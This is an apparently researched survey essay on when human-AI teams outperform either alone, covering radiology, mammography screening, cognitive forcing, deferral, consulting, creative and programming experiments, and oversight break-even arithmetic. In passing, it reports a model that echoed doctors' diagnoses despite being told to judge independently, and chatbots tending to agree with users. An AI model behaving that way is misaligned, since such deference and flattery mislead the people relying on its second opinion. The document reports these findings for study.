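Experts can judge a case without the AI, but this protects them only partly against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives figures from an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with an AI that was sometimes wrong. When the AI was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

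Beginners also have the most to gain when the AI is right. In the trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a chatbot chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, and those without one 32.4%. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* concludes from other studies that junior doctors both benefit most from correct alerts and suffer most from incorrect ones. So whether an AI helps beginners overall depends heavily on how often it is right.

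Neither the kidney trial nor the heart-sound study found that experience made a difference, though both were too small to rule one out. The 2024 review found no difference in synergy between experts and non-experts either. Experts may trust their own judgement more and so reject more of the AI's bad advice but also more of its good advice, and these two effects could cancel out in an average.

Knowing how far to trust one's own judgement may matter as much as the judgement itself. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, tested this with data from Agarwal's 227 radiologists. Martin used 15 findings instead of the two in Agarwal's main analysis, and on this measure the AI raised average accuracy slightly, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more. Being one standard deviation closer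 went with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points, about as large as the average gain from the AI. However, the link is fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant under a more detailed measure of how well confidence matched accuracy.

Displaying the AI's confidence seems to help people less than expected in deciding when to rely on the AI and when to rely on themselves. The radiologists in Agarwal's study saw exact probabilities, had studied 50 example cases with the AI's output and had passed a comprehension test, yet uncertain predictions still made them perform worse. They didn't know how much the AI's prediction added to what they had already seen.

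Long experience with a system changes how people use it, but researchers can't always interpret the change. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. Finding out would require independent diagnoses of the scans on which they disagreed with the AI and of a sample of those on which they agreed. Patient mortality did not change, but it is a crude measure of whether radiologists were catching the AI's mistakes.

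### What people can check for themselves

People who catch an AI's mistakes usually have something to examine besides its answer. Participants in the heart-sound study could replay each recording as often as they liked, and many heard a murmur in a recording the AI had called normal, or heard nothing wrong in one it had called abnormal. Being able to see the images is probably also why people in Hemmer's picture experiment did well with an AI that failed on easy ones.

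Agarwal's radiologists also had useful information that the AI lacked. Among patients with similar AI predictions, they gave higher probabilities to those who had the finding than to those who didn't. Some of this information could have come from the clinical history, which the AI never received. For example, a cloudy area on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely. The radiologists' difficulty was in combining what they knew with the AI's prediction.

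*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its answers are harder to verify. This puts the public at a disadvantage, because they can't read a scan or recall how a disease usually develops. Still, some chatbot users in Bean's trial noticed mistakes and steered the conversation away from them. One appears to have deliberately held back information and used it later to test whether the suggested conditions fitted. This is a sensible check for someone without medical training, but the chatbot has to make its suggestions from an incomplete description.

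## How the order and division of work change the result

Even if people can't reliably tell when an AI is wrong, a team can still decide who sees what first and who handles which cases. If process matters as much as Kasparov thought, changing these arrangements should noticeably change the result, even with the same person and the same AI.

Simple arithmetic shows how it could. Take the earlier example of an AI that is right in 90% of cases and a person who is right in 80%, with independent errors. Tossing a coin to settle disagreements gives 85%, and always following the AI gives 90%. Now suppose the AI can flag a fifth of the cases as difficult. It is right in 60% of those and 97.5% of the rest, which still averages 90%, while the person is right in 80% of both groups. If the person decides the flagged cases and the AI decides the others, the team is right in 94%:

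0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 97.5% = 94%

The team's gain over the AI alone is the share of cases passed to the person, multiplied by how much more accurate the person is on those cases. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of all cases and flags 20% of them for a person. If the AI would get 60% of the flagged cases right and the person gets 80% right, the team gains 4 percentage points (0.2 × 20). If the person is also right in only 60% of them, the team stays at 90%. If the AI flags cases at random, it would have got 90% of them right by itself, so passing them to the person lowers the team's accuracy by two points. Whether this process works therefore depends on whether the task includes cases where the person is better, and whether the team can identify them in advance.

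Ferrario describes a more general proof of this by Donahue and colleagues (2022), which assumes that on each type of case, the team does no better than its better member and no worse than its weaker one. Such a team can't achieve synergy if neither member's accuracy varies between types of case, or if one member is at least as good as the other on every type.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

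Someone who sees the AI's answer first may look for reasons to agree with it. Designers can counter this with cognitive forcing, which interrupts people so that they think about a case before accepting an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" as examples from these fields.

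Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and explained its suggested replacements. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, in some cases with a warning when the AI was unsure. Others had to answer first and could then revise, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. These are the shares who picked the right ingredient:

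| Meals | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Those where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, though people without any AI still did much better. Across all meals, cognitive forcing made no significant difference to the share of right answers. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people answered correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 67% with cognitive forcing. The extra thought seems to have led them to reject some good suggestions as well as bad ones. Both groups would have scored 75% by accepting every suggestion.

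The three cognitive forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a simple delay. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to do better on the AI's mistakes with the designs they liked and trusted less. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from cognitive forcing on the full task of choosing both the ingredient to replace and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, their score rose from 2% to 11%, while everyone else's rose from 3% to 6%.

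Judging first did not help in the heart-sound study by Schlicker and colleagues, in which the AI gradually broke down. In the last block, where every suggestion was wrong, participants who had judged first scored 52% and the others 65%. The researchers had predicted the opposite, but with 24 people in each group, the gap is less than two standard errors. They suggest that making doctors judge first may still help keep their own diagnostic skills from fading.

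### The AI as first or second opinion

In the diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own scored three points higher than those who saw it afterwards. The 95% interval runs from about −2 to 8 points, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine points higher, a statistically significant difference.

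One possible reason is that the AI was better at these cases than the doctors. Seeing its answer first pulls people towards it, which helps them when it is usually right. By the same reasoning, people should do worse when they see a bad AI's answer first, but the last block of the heart-sound study showed no sign of this.

The order also affected the AI. Everett and colleagues told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, then checked 58 cases to see whether it had. The model's list included all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, and in 3% when it had not. A doctor who asks for a second opinion this way may get their own diagnoses back. The doctor's and the model's errors also become more correlated, which leaves the team with fewer disagreements to learn from. A better process would keep the doctor's answer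 from the model until it had finished its own analysis.

*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 52 clinical studies. According to the summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. But this compares studies that probably also differed in their tasks and AI systems. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which people made better decisions when they answered before seeing the AI's recommendation. The evidence so far doesn't favour one order for all tasks.

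### Explanations

Explanations are meant to help people spot an AI's faulty reasoning. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that earlier experiments had nearly always tested explanations with an AI much more accurate than the participants. In one experiment, people alone identified 51% of fake reviews correctly, the AI 87% and the team 75%. Explanations brought such teams closer to the AI's accuracy, but telling people to accept every AI answer would also have done this.

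Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, with highlighted words for reviews and a short written argument for logic questions. Each condition had about 100 people.

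Every kind of team did better than both people alone and the AI alone on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Teams scored 89% when they saw the AI's confidence without an explanation, and 88% with explanations of the AI's chosen answer. Explanations made no significant difference on the other tasks either, even when a person had written them.

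On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes on that task easy to see and learned to rely on it less.

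The researchers also tried an adaptive version, in which the AI explained only its own answer when its confidence was high and added the case for the runner-up when its confidence was low. As intended, people became less likely to agree with the AI when its confidence was low. But to do better they also had to find the right answer, and the team's accuracy didn't significantly improve.

Participants in this experiment learned after every answer whether they were right. The feedback reanalysis of the 2024 review linked such feedback to better results from explanations, but in this experiment synergy occurred with or without AI explanations. The bonuses may also have contributed. In the task that used reviews, the largest bonuses went to people who scored above 90%, which nobody could reach by copying the AI, because it was right 84% of the time.

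Explanations don't seem to protect experts from a bad AI either. Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone* describes an experiment in which hundreds of clinicians diagnosed the causes of patients' acute breathing problems. When the researchers biased the AI, the clinicians' accuracy fell by 11 points despite its explanations.

### Deferral and delegation

In all of these arrangements the person decides every case, but under deferral the person decides only some cases, as in the example that reached 94%.

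The simplest rule sends a case to the person whenever the AI's confidence is low. But a case that is hard for the AI may be just as hard for the person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a way to train a model that takes the expert's abilities into account. The model can either answer or defer, and the aim is to minimise the mistakes of the whole system:

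system's mistakes = AI's mistakes on the cases it keeps + expert's mistakes on the cases it passes on

The team makes the fewest errors on average if the model defers to the expert whenever the expert is more likely to be right. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right on a first case and the expert 65%, while on a second case the model has a 90% chance and the expert 97%. A rule based only on the model's confidence would give the first case to the expert and leave the second to the model, but the best rule does the reverse.

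A model can't easily learn this rule by counting mistakes, because a small adjustment to the model usually leaves the count unchanged and so doesn't show which way to adjust it next. Mozannar and Sontag replaced the count with a smooth measure, adapted from the one developers ordinarily use to train classifiers. In effect, deferring becomes one more possible answer, and the model gets credit for it in training when the expert was right. They proved the measure consistent, which roughly means that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it leads to the best rule.

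The method needs a record of the expert's answers to cases like those the system will handle. An allocation rule that fits one radiologist may not fit a colleague, and it can go out of date as the expert learns or the cases change. Ferrario lists later methods that choose among several experts, including one by Hemmer and colleagues that trains the classifier together with the system that allocates cases.

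In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), Fügener, Grahl and colleagues compared delegation in each direction on an image classification task at which the AI was better than people. When the AI chose which images to pass to people, the team did better than the AI alone, even if the people were not very good at the task. When people chose which images to pass to the AI, the team did not do better than the AI alone. The participants appreciated the AI's help and tried to delegate sensibly, but they misjudged which images they could classify themselves.

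An experiment by Hemmer and colleagues (2023) also found synergy when the AI decided which cases to keep and which to pass to a person. Both experiments used images, so they are weaker evidence about work in which people can more easily tell what they know. An AI may also allocate poorly when cases differ from its training data, because it can be confident and wrong about them. Under deferral, nobody checks the cases the AI keeps, so its confident mistakes go uncorrected.

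### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest trial of a new division of work was in breast cancer screening. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram, although breast radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial in south-west Sweden tested whether an AI could decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening (*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, 2025). In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored below 10, and two read each scan that scored 10, about 7% of the total.

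The radiologists could see the risk score from the start. The researchers showed it because they expected it to make radiologists more alert on high-risk scans and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. For scans with a score of 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas, but it hid the marks until the radiologist chose to show them. Radiologists were told to do this only at the end of the reading, which meant judging the scan without the marks first. Radiologists made every decision to call a woman back for further tests.

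The final results appeared in January 2026, after two years of follow-up. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. In the table below, the interval cancer rates and the sensitivity come from Gommers and colleagues, the interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and everything else comes from Hernström and colleagues.

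| Outcome | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Most scans had one reader instead of two, which would normally be expected to lead to more missed cancers, so the AI's information must have more than made up for the missing second reader.

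The result for interval cancers is less certain. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that the new procedure was no more than 20% worse, and the result met that standard. The phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in Lund University's headline goes further than this result supports.

Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found, which for the AI group is 338 ÷ (338 + 82), or 80.5%. The improvement was statistically significant, but it came mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, with only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers might have gone unnoticed until a later screening, and a few might never have caused harm. Most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade form of early cancer,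 so earlier detection is a likely benefit. Results from the next screening round would show more clearly how large that benefit is.

The trial doesn't establish synergy, because no group had the AI reading alone. Recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have meant recalling about 7% of the AI group, but the radiologists recalled only 2.1%. They recalled only 39% of the women in the program's highest-risk category, roughly the top 1% of scans, although their instructions were to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists clearly filtered out many false alarms. But an AI working alone could use a stricter threshold, and the trial can't show how many cancers it would then miss.

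The trial also doesn't isolate the effect of the arrangement, since the control group had no AI. Studies that used AI differently offer some indirect evidence. Hernström and colleagues cite one from Sweden and one from Hungary, in which a single reader plus AI found 4–5% more cancers than double reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists in the Swedish study didn't see the AI's results, and scans above a set score went to a consensus meeting. Hernström and colleagues think MASAI's larger gain could come from letting radiologists use the AI's information while reading, though the studies also used different software.

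The gain also grew during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the interim figures for the first 80,033 women, when AI-supported screening had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading had found 5.1. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the system as they found out which recalled women had cancer. If so, they had feedback that most laboratory participants lack. Chance could also explain the increase.

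### How large the effects are

Changes in process can be compared with the gap in ability between the person and the AI:

| Experiment | Change in process | Effect on the team's score | Gap between person and AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, choosing ingredients | Cognitive forcing instead of showing the suggestion at once | +1 point | 33 points |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis | AI's analysis before the doctor's instead of after | +3 points | 12 points |
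| Bansal and colleagues, beer reviews | Explanation added to the AI's confidence | −1 point | 2 points |
| Hemmer and colleagues (2023), images | AI passes some images to people instead of working alone | +9 points | 8 points |

None of the first three effects is statistically significant, and in each of those experiments the person still decided every case. Changing the order of opinions or adding an explanation can't do much if people can still reject an AI that is far more accurate than they are. Everett's structured comparison of the doctor's view with the AI's may have had a larger effect, but the only evidence for this is the contrast with Goh's earlier trial.

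Dividing the cases produced the largest gain in the table, and *AutoAnalysis* also linked dividing the work to more synergy. But the evidence comes from few experiments.

Some results are more consistent across studies than others. In both the pilot and the main study by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people follow the AI more, even when it was wrong, though not on every task. Cognitive forcing helped people avoid following a wrong AI in the meal experiment but not in the heart-sound study. In breast screening, several studies found more cancers with AI support. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, cites two non-randomised studies with increases of 17% and 18%. The studies with comparable figures all found an increase, but its size varied widely, from 4% to 29%.

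A good division of work may stop helping if the AI improves. In the example at the start, the team reached 94% because the person was right in 80% of the flagged cases and the AI in only 60%. If a new version of the AI also got 80% of those cases right, it would score 94% by itself, and sending them to the person would not raise the score.

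## Writing, programming and research

A person and an AI can both contribute to a marketing plan, a story or a program without having to choose between two finished answers. Such work can also be good in several ways, whereas a mammogram has a right answer. These differences might favour teams on creation tasks. The 2024 review found a better average result for teams on creation tasks than on decision tasks, though the gain on creation tasks could have been due to chance. Larger experiments have studied office work, programming and research, but most measured how much AI helped people, and very few measured what the AI would have produced alone.

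### Consultants with GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (working paper 2023, journal article 2026), tested 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had OpenAI's GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it.

In one part of the experiment, consultants worked on 18 linked tasks about inventing a new shoe and bringing it to market. The working paper reported that those with GPT-4 completed 12% more of them, worked 25% faster and produced answers that graders rated about 40% higher. Consultants who had scored in the lower half on an earlier test gained the most.

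For the other part, the researchers chose a problem that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet seemed to favour one brand, but details in the interviews changed the answer. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with 70% of those given only GPT-4 and 60% of those given both GPT-4 and the introduction.

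That loss rules out synergy on the brand problem, whatever GPT-4 would have scored alone. The gains on the shoe tasks show augmentation but not necessarily synergy, because GPT-4 alone might have done as well as the consultants who used it.

The two parts also differed in the kind of work they required. The shoe tasks called for ideas and persuasive writing, while the brand problem had one right answer and required people to reconcile conflicting evidence. Newer models may well solve the brand problem, but the result remains relevant to how people use AI, because many trained analysts accepted a wrong recommendation even though they had all the evidence in front of them.

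### An AI or a colleague

Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, compared help from an AI with help from another person. In their experiment, 791 staff at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble each spent a day between May and July 2024 developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one technical and one commercial specialist. The AI was a chat tool built on GPT-4, or GPT-4o at the July workshop.

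Experts marked each entry from 1 to 10 without knowing which group it came from. In this table, quality is the difference from people working alone without AI, in standard deviations:

| Who produced the entry | Entries | Quality | Average length | Share in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 | 381 words | 5.8% |
| Two people | 115 | +0.24 | 412 words | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 886 words | 7.7% |
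| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 925 words | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Adding a colleague barely raised average quality for someone who already had AI. Giving AI to a pair raised quality by 0.15 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The AI and the colleague seem to have supplied much the same thing, probably knowledge from outside the person's own field. Technical staff working alone tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI this difference disappeared.

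Pairs with AI produced the largest share of top entries, but the share was not significantly higher than for pairs without AI or individuals with AI. The difference may therefore not mean that two people and an AI are best at producing exceptional work.

The experiment also separated having ideas from choosing among them by asking everyone to write five ideas and develop one. The ideas were better on average in the groups with AI, but those groups picked their own best idea only about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI and 20% for a random choice. The better ideas more than made up for the worse choices. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the groups with AI chose worse because a chatbot tends to agree with its user, while a colleague objects. People may also find it harder to judge ideas they didn't fully work out themselves.

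Many participants took more than three-quarters of the sentences in their final entry almost word for word from the AI. An AI working alone from the same brief might therefore have scored nearly as well as they did, or better, but the experiment had no AI-only group.

### More ads, and more alike

Ju and Aral (*Collaborating with AI Agents*, 2025) also compared an AI partner with a human one. In October 2024 they gave 2,234 online participants 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each person worked with either another participant or an agent based on GPT-4o, without knowing which. The agent could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit an ad.

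People with an AI partner submitted 50% more ads per worker than people paired with another person. But a human pair has two workers, and based on the totals, each pair submitted about 7.7 ads, compared with about 5.8 for each person with an AI. The AI was therefore less productive as a partner than a second person, though presumably much cheaper.

On a seven-point scale, independent raters scored the text from human-AI teams 0.32 points higher than the text from human pairs, and the images 0.14 points lower. Ju and Aral then ran 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared about five million times. The two kinds of team did about equally well overall.

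These results can't establish synergy or even augmentation, because neither people nor the AI worked alone. They do suggest that process may matter, since people who sent their AI partner more messages about the task and fewer social ones produced more ads and better ones. But participants chose how to write to their partner, so those who gave clearer instructions may also have been better at making ads.

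The ads from human-AI teams were also more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had found the same pattern in fiction, in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024). They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some wrote unaided, some could request one idea from GPT-4, and others up to five. Readers rated the stories by writers with access to up to five ideas about 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness than the unaided stories. The usefulness measure included how publishable a story was. The less creative writers gained most. But stories by writers with access to AI ideas resembled one another more than the unaided stories did.

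Similarity matters when somebody will use only the best of many attempts. Suppose a company collects ten ideas whose quality varies independently. The best will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the quality of the ideas is correlated, because they share the same strengths and weaknesses, the figure falls to:

1.54 × √(1 − correlation)

If AI improved every idea by 0.37 standard deviations, the gain for individuals at Procter & Gamble, the best of ten independent ideas would rise on average from 1.54 to 1.91. But if AI also made the quality of the ideas correlate at 0.5, the best would average only 1.46, below the level without AI. The gain would disappear at a correlation of about 0.42. None of these experiments measured this correlation, because they compared the wording or meaning of texts. At Procter & Gamble, the gap between each entrant's best and worst ideas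 stayed about the same with AI, so any such loss would have to come from similarity between different entrants.

### Developers who thought they were faster

In 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a trial with 16 experienced developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, by Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues, covered 246 tasks in software projects the developers had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Most who used it chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

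Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

The developers knew their projects extremely well, so the AI had less to contribute. They spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and correcting code that didn't meet the project's standards. Staff at Procter & Gamble who used AI made the opposite mistake. They produced better entries than staff without it, but were nine percentage points less likely to expect a place in the top tenth. People's impressions are therefore poor evidence of how much AI helped them.

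*We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) gives early results from a follow-up that METR began in August 2025. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. But between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. If AI would have helped most on those tasks, it saved more time than these estimates suggest. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that its data could not reliably show by how much.

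METR also ran a small test of AI working alone, which neither trial measured. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' automatic tests on 38% of them. METR's staff reviewed the code that passed and judged that none of it was ready to use. Fixing the problems, which included missing documentation and too few tests, would have taken 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time a developer needed for the whole task. Early-2025 AI still needed a person to finish this kind of work, even though people were slower when they could use AI.

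### Experts and an AI researcher

By late 2026 AI could do much more of a programming job, and researchers had begun to test whether it could also decide what to program. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well people and AI models design experiments and draw conclusions from them. Its eight tasks came from AI research and included choosing training data and training a small language model.

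In every run, a "Researcher" described experiments in words and a "Coder", always the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, carried them out and reported the results. The Researcher was either one of 20 AI models or one of 24 human experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each run could use up to 40 hours of computation on one H100, an AI chip. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

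Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computation each side needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ AI's computing time

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the final score of the weaker one. If the expert reached that score after 40 hours and the AI after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This figure compares the AI's average with the best human attempt, which favours the experts. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, including computing, while an expert's cost $9,123.

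An AI wrote and ran all the experts' code, so their side was in effect a human-AI team with a clear division of labour. Two AI models beat this team, but the rules barred the experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. No group had an expert and Opus 5.5 planning together, so Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether such a team would have beaten both.

The run records give some idea of what an expert might have added. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

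But good habits of this kind may be possible without a person. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments until it had written a set amount of text or the current experiment had finished. The model then often predicted results and stated when it would abandon an experiment. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the uncertainty interval includes no improvement.

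The experts didn't stand out for originality either. None of their solutions, and none of the 540 by AI models, contained a component that was new to the research literature. Of the experts' solutions, 92% applied or combined published methods without changing them.

Both sides were given the problem, which, as *rTaste* (2026) points out, leaves out the choice of what to study. The tasks also gave quick and reliable scores, which research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance. The experts also never did the tasks without the scoring method, and they might have slowed down too.

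### AI research under expert guidance

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in old 1024-bit versions of RSA, a widely used encryption method. One lets an attacker get round older protections on digital signatures. The other concerns breaking many keys at once by factoring the large numbers they depend on. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) reports that the work took weeks.

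"Guidance" could mean suggesting the decisive idea, or only picking the target and checking the answer, which would contribute less to the result. To find out how much the experts added, DeepMind would have to run the same agents without them, on the same target and with the same computing time, and there is no published result from such a test. One success is also weak evidence of how often guided agents succeed, since organisations rarely announce projects that found nothing.

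In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) describes machines that need less guidance. Ross King, a British computer scientist, led the team that built Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s. Adam formed hypotheses, chose and ran experiments to decide between them, and revised its conclusions. People still chose the field and supplied the biological knowledge Adam started from. King thinks human scientists remain better at recognising important questions and at the practical side of experiments. This is an experienced researcher's judgement, and the survey includes no measurements to test it.

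### Measuring synergy without a right answer

It is easy to measure how an image classifier performs alone, but "the AI alone" is harder to define for open-ended work, because somebody has to write the brief, decide how long the AI may work and choose which draft to submit. A careless one-line prompt makes the AI look weak, while an expert's detailed brief already contains some of the expert's judgement. TasteVal avoided much of this problem by giving the experts and the models the same written task, budget and coder. Other experimenters could do so by giving the AI the participants' brief and submitting its first complete answer.

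Whether a team achieves synergy may depend on how the researcher measures its work. METR's automatic tests accepted code that reviewers considered unfinished. At Procter & Gamble, AI improved the marks for quality and novelty but made no significant difference to how feasible the ideas were. In the ad experiment, human-AI teams produced better text and human pairs produced better images, but the public responded about equally to both groups' ads.

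Disagreement between graders also shrinks the measured effect. Inconsistent marking widens the spread of the scores, which lowers Hedges' g. Suppose a team is better than its stronger member by half a standard deviation of true quality, and that each grader's random error varies as much as quality does. With one grader per piece of work, the measured effect would be:

0.5 ÷ √(1 + 1) = 0.35

If the researchers average the marks of three graders, g would be 0.5 ÷ √(1 + 1/3), or 0.43. Two studies of equally good teams can therefore report different values of g just because one used more graders. Using fewer graders doesn't change the sign of the effect on average, but it makes a small gain or loss harder to detect.

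### Which features of the task matter

The best-supported cause is how good the AI is at each part of the job. In the ad experiment, the same people working with the same AI in the same session did better than human pairs on text and worse on images, so differences in talent or working arrangements between studies can't explain the contrast. This isn't proof, because people also delegated more of the writing to the AI, and Ju and Aral didn't measure the AI's text and images separately from the team's. The consultants' results suggest the same cause, though their two sets of tasks also differed in other ways.

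Clear feedback probably matters too. Withholding the scoring method in TasteVal changed the feedback but not the underlying task, so the comparison can establish a cause. The estimated effect was large but uncertain, and it was measured only for the AI. If people cope better than AI with unclear goals, a team could help more on such tasks, but nobody gave the experts the same test.

The evidence on divisibility is weaker, because Vaccaro and colleagues found only a correlation between dividing the work and synergy. TasteVal compared the two approaches using copies of Opus 4.8. Its multiplier was 0.84 when one copy planned and another wrote the code, and 0.80 when one copy did everything, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Splitting a job between two equally able workers seems to add little, so any benefit for a human-AI team would have to come from the two being good at different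 parts of the job.

No experiment here varied how open-ended the task was while holding the AI's ability constant. In three kinds of open-ended work, GPT-4 helped consultants invent shoes, early-2025 AI tools slowed expert programmers, and Opus 5.5 outperformed experts who had an AI to do their coding.

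## When human oversight improves results

Banks, courts and employers often use AI for decisions with a definite answer but let a human reviewer override it. Whether this raises accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong, what share of its mistakes the reviewer corrects, and what share of its correct decisions the reviewer wrongly overrides.

### The break-even point

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly reverses 5% of its correct decisions. If the AI gets 10 of 100 cases wrong, the reviewer corrects 6 and spoils 4.5 of the other 90, so accuracy rises by 1.5 percentage points. If the AI gets only 5 wrong, the reviewer corrects 3 and spoils 4.75, and accuracy falls by 1.75 points. In general:

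change in accuracy = 60% × error rate − 5% × (1 − error rate)

The gain disappears when the error rate falls to 5 ÷ 65, or about 7.7%. Below that rate, the same reviewer makes results worse, as people who think the task matters most would predict.

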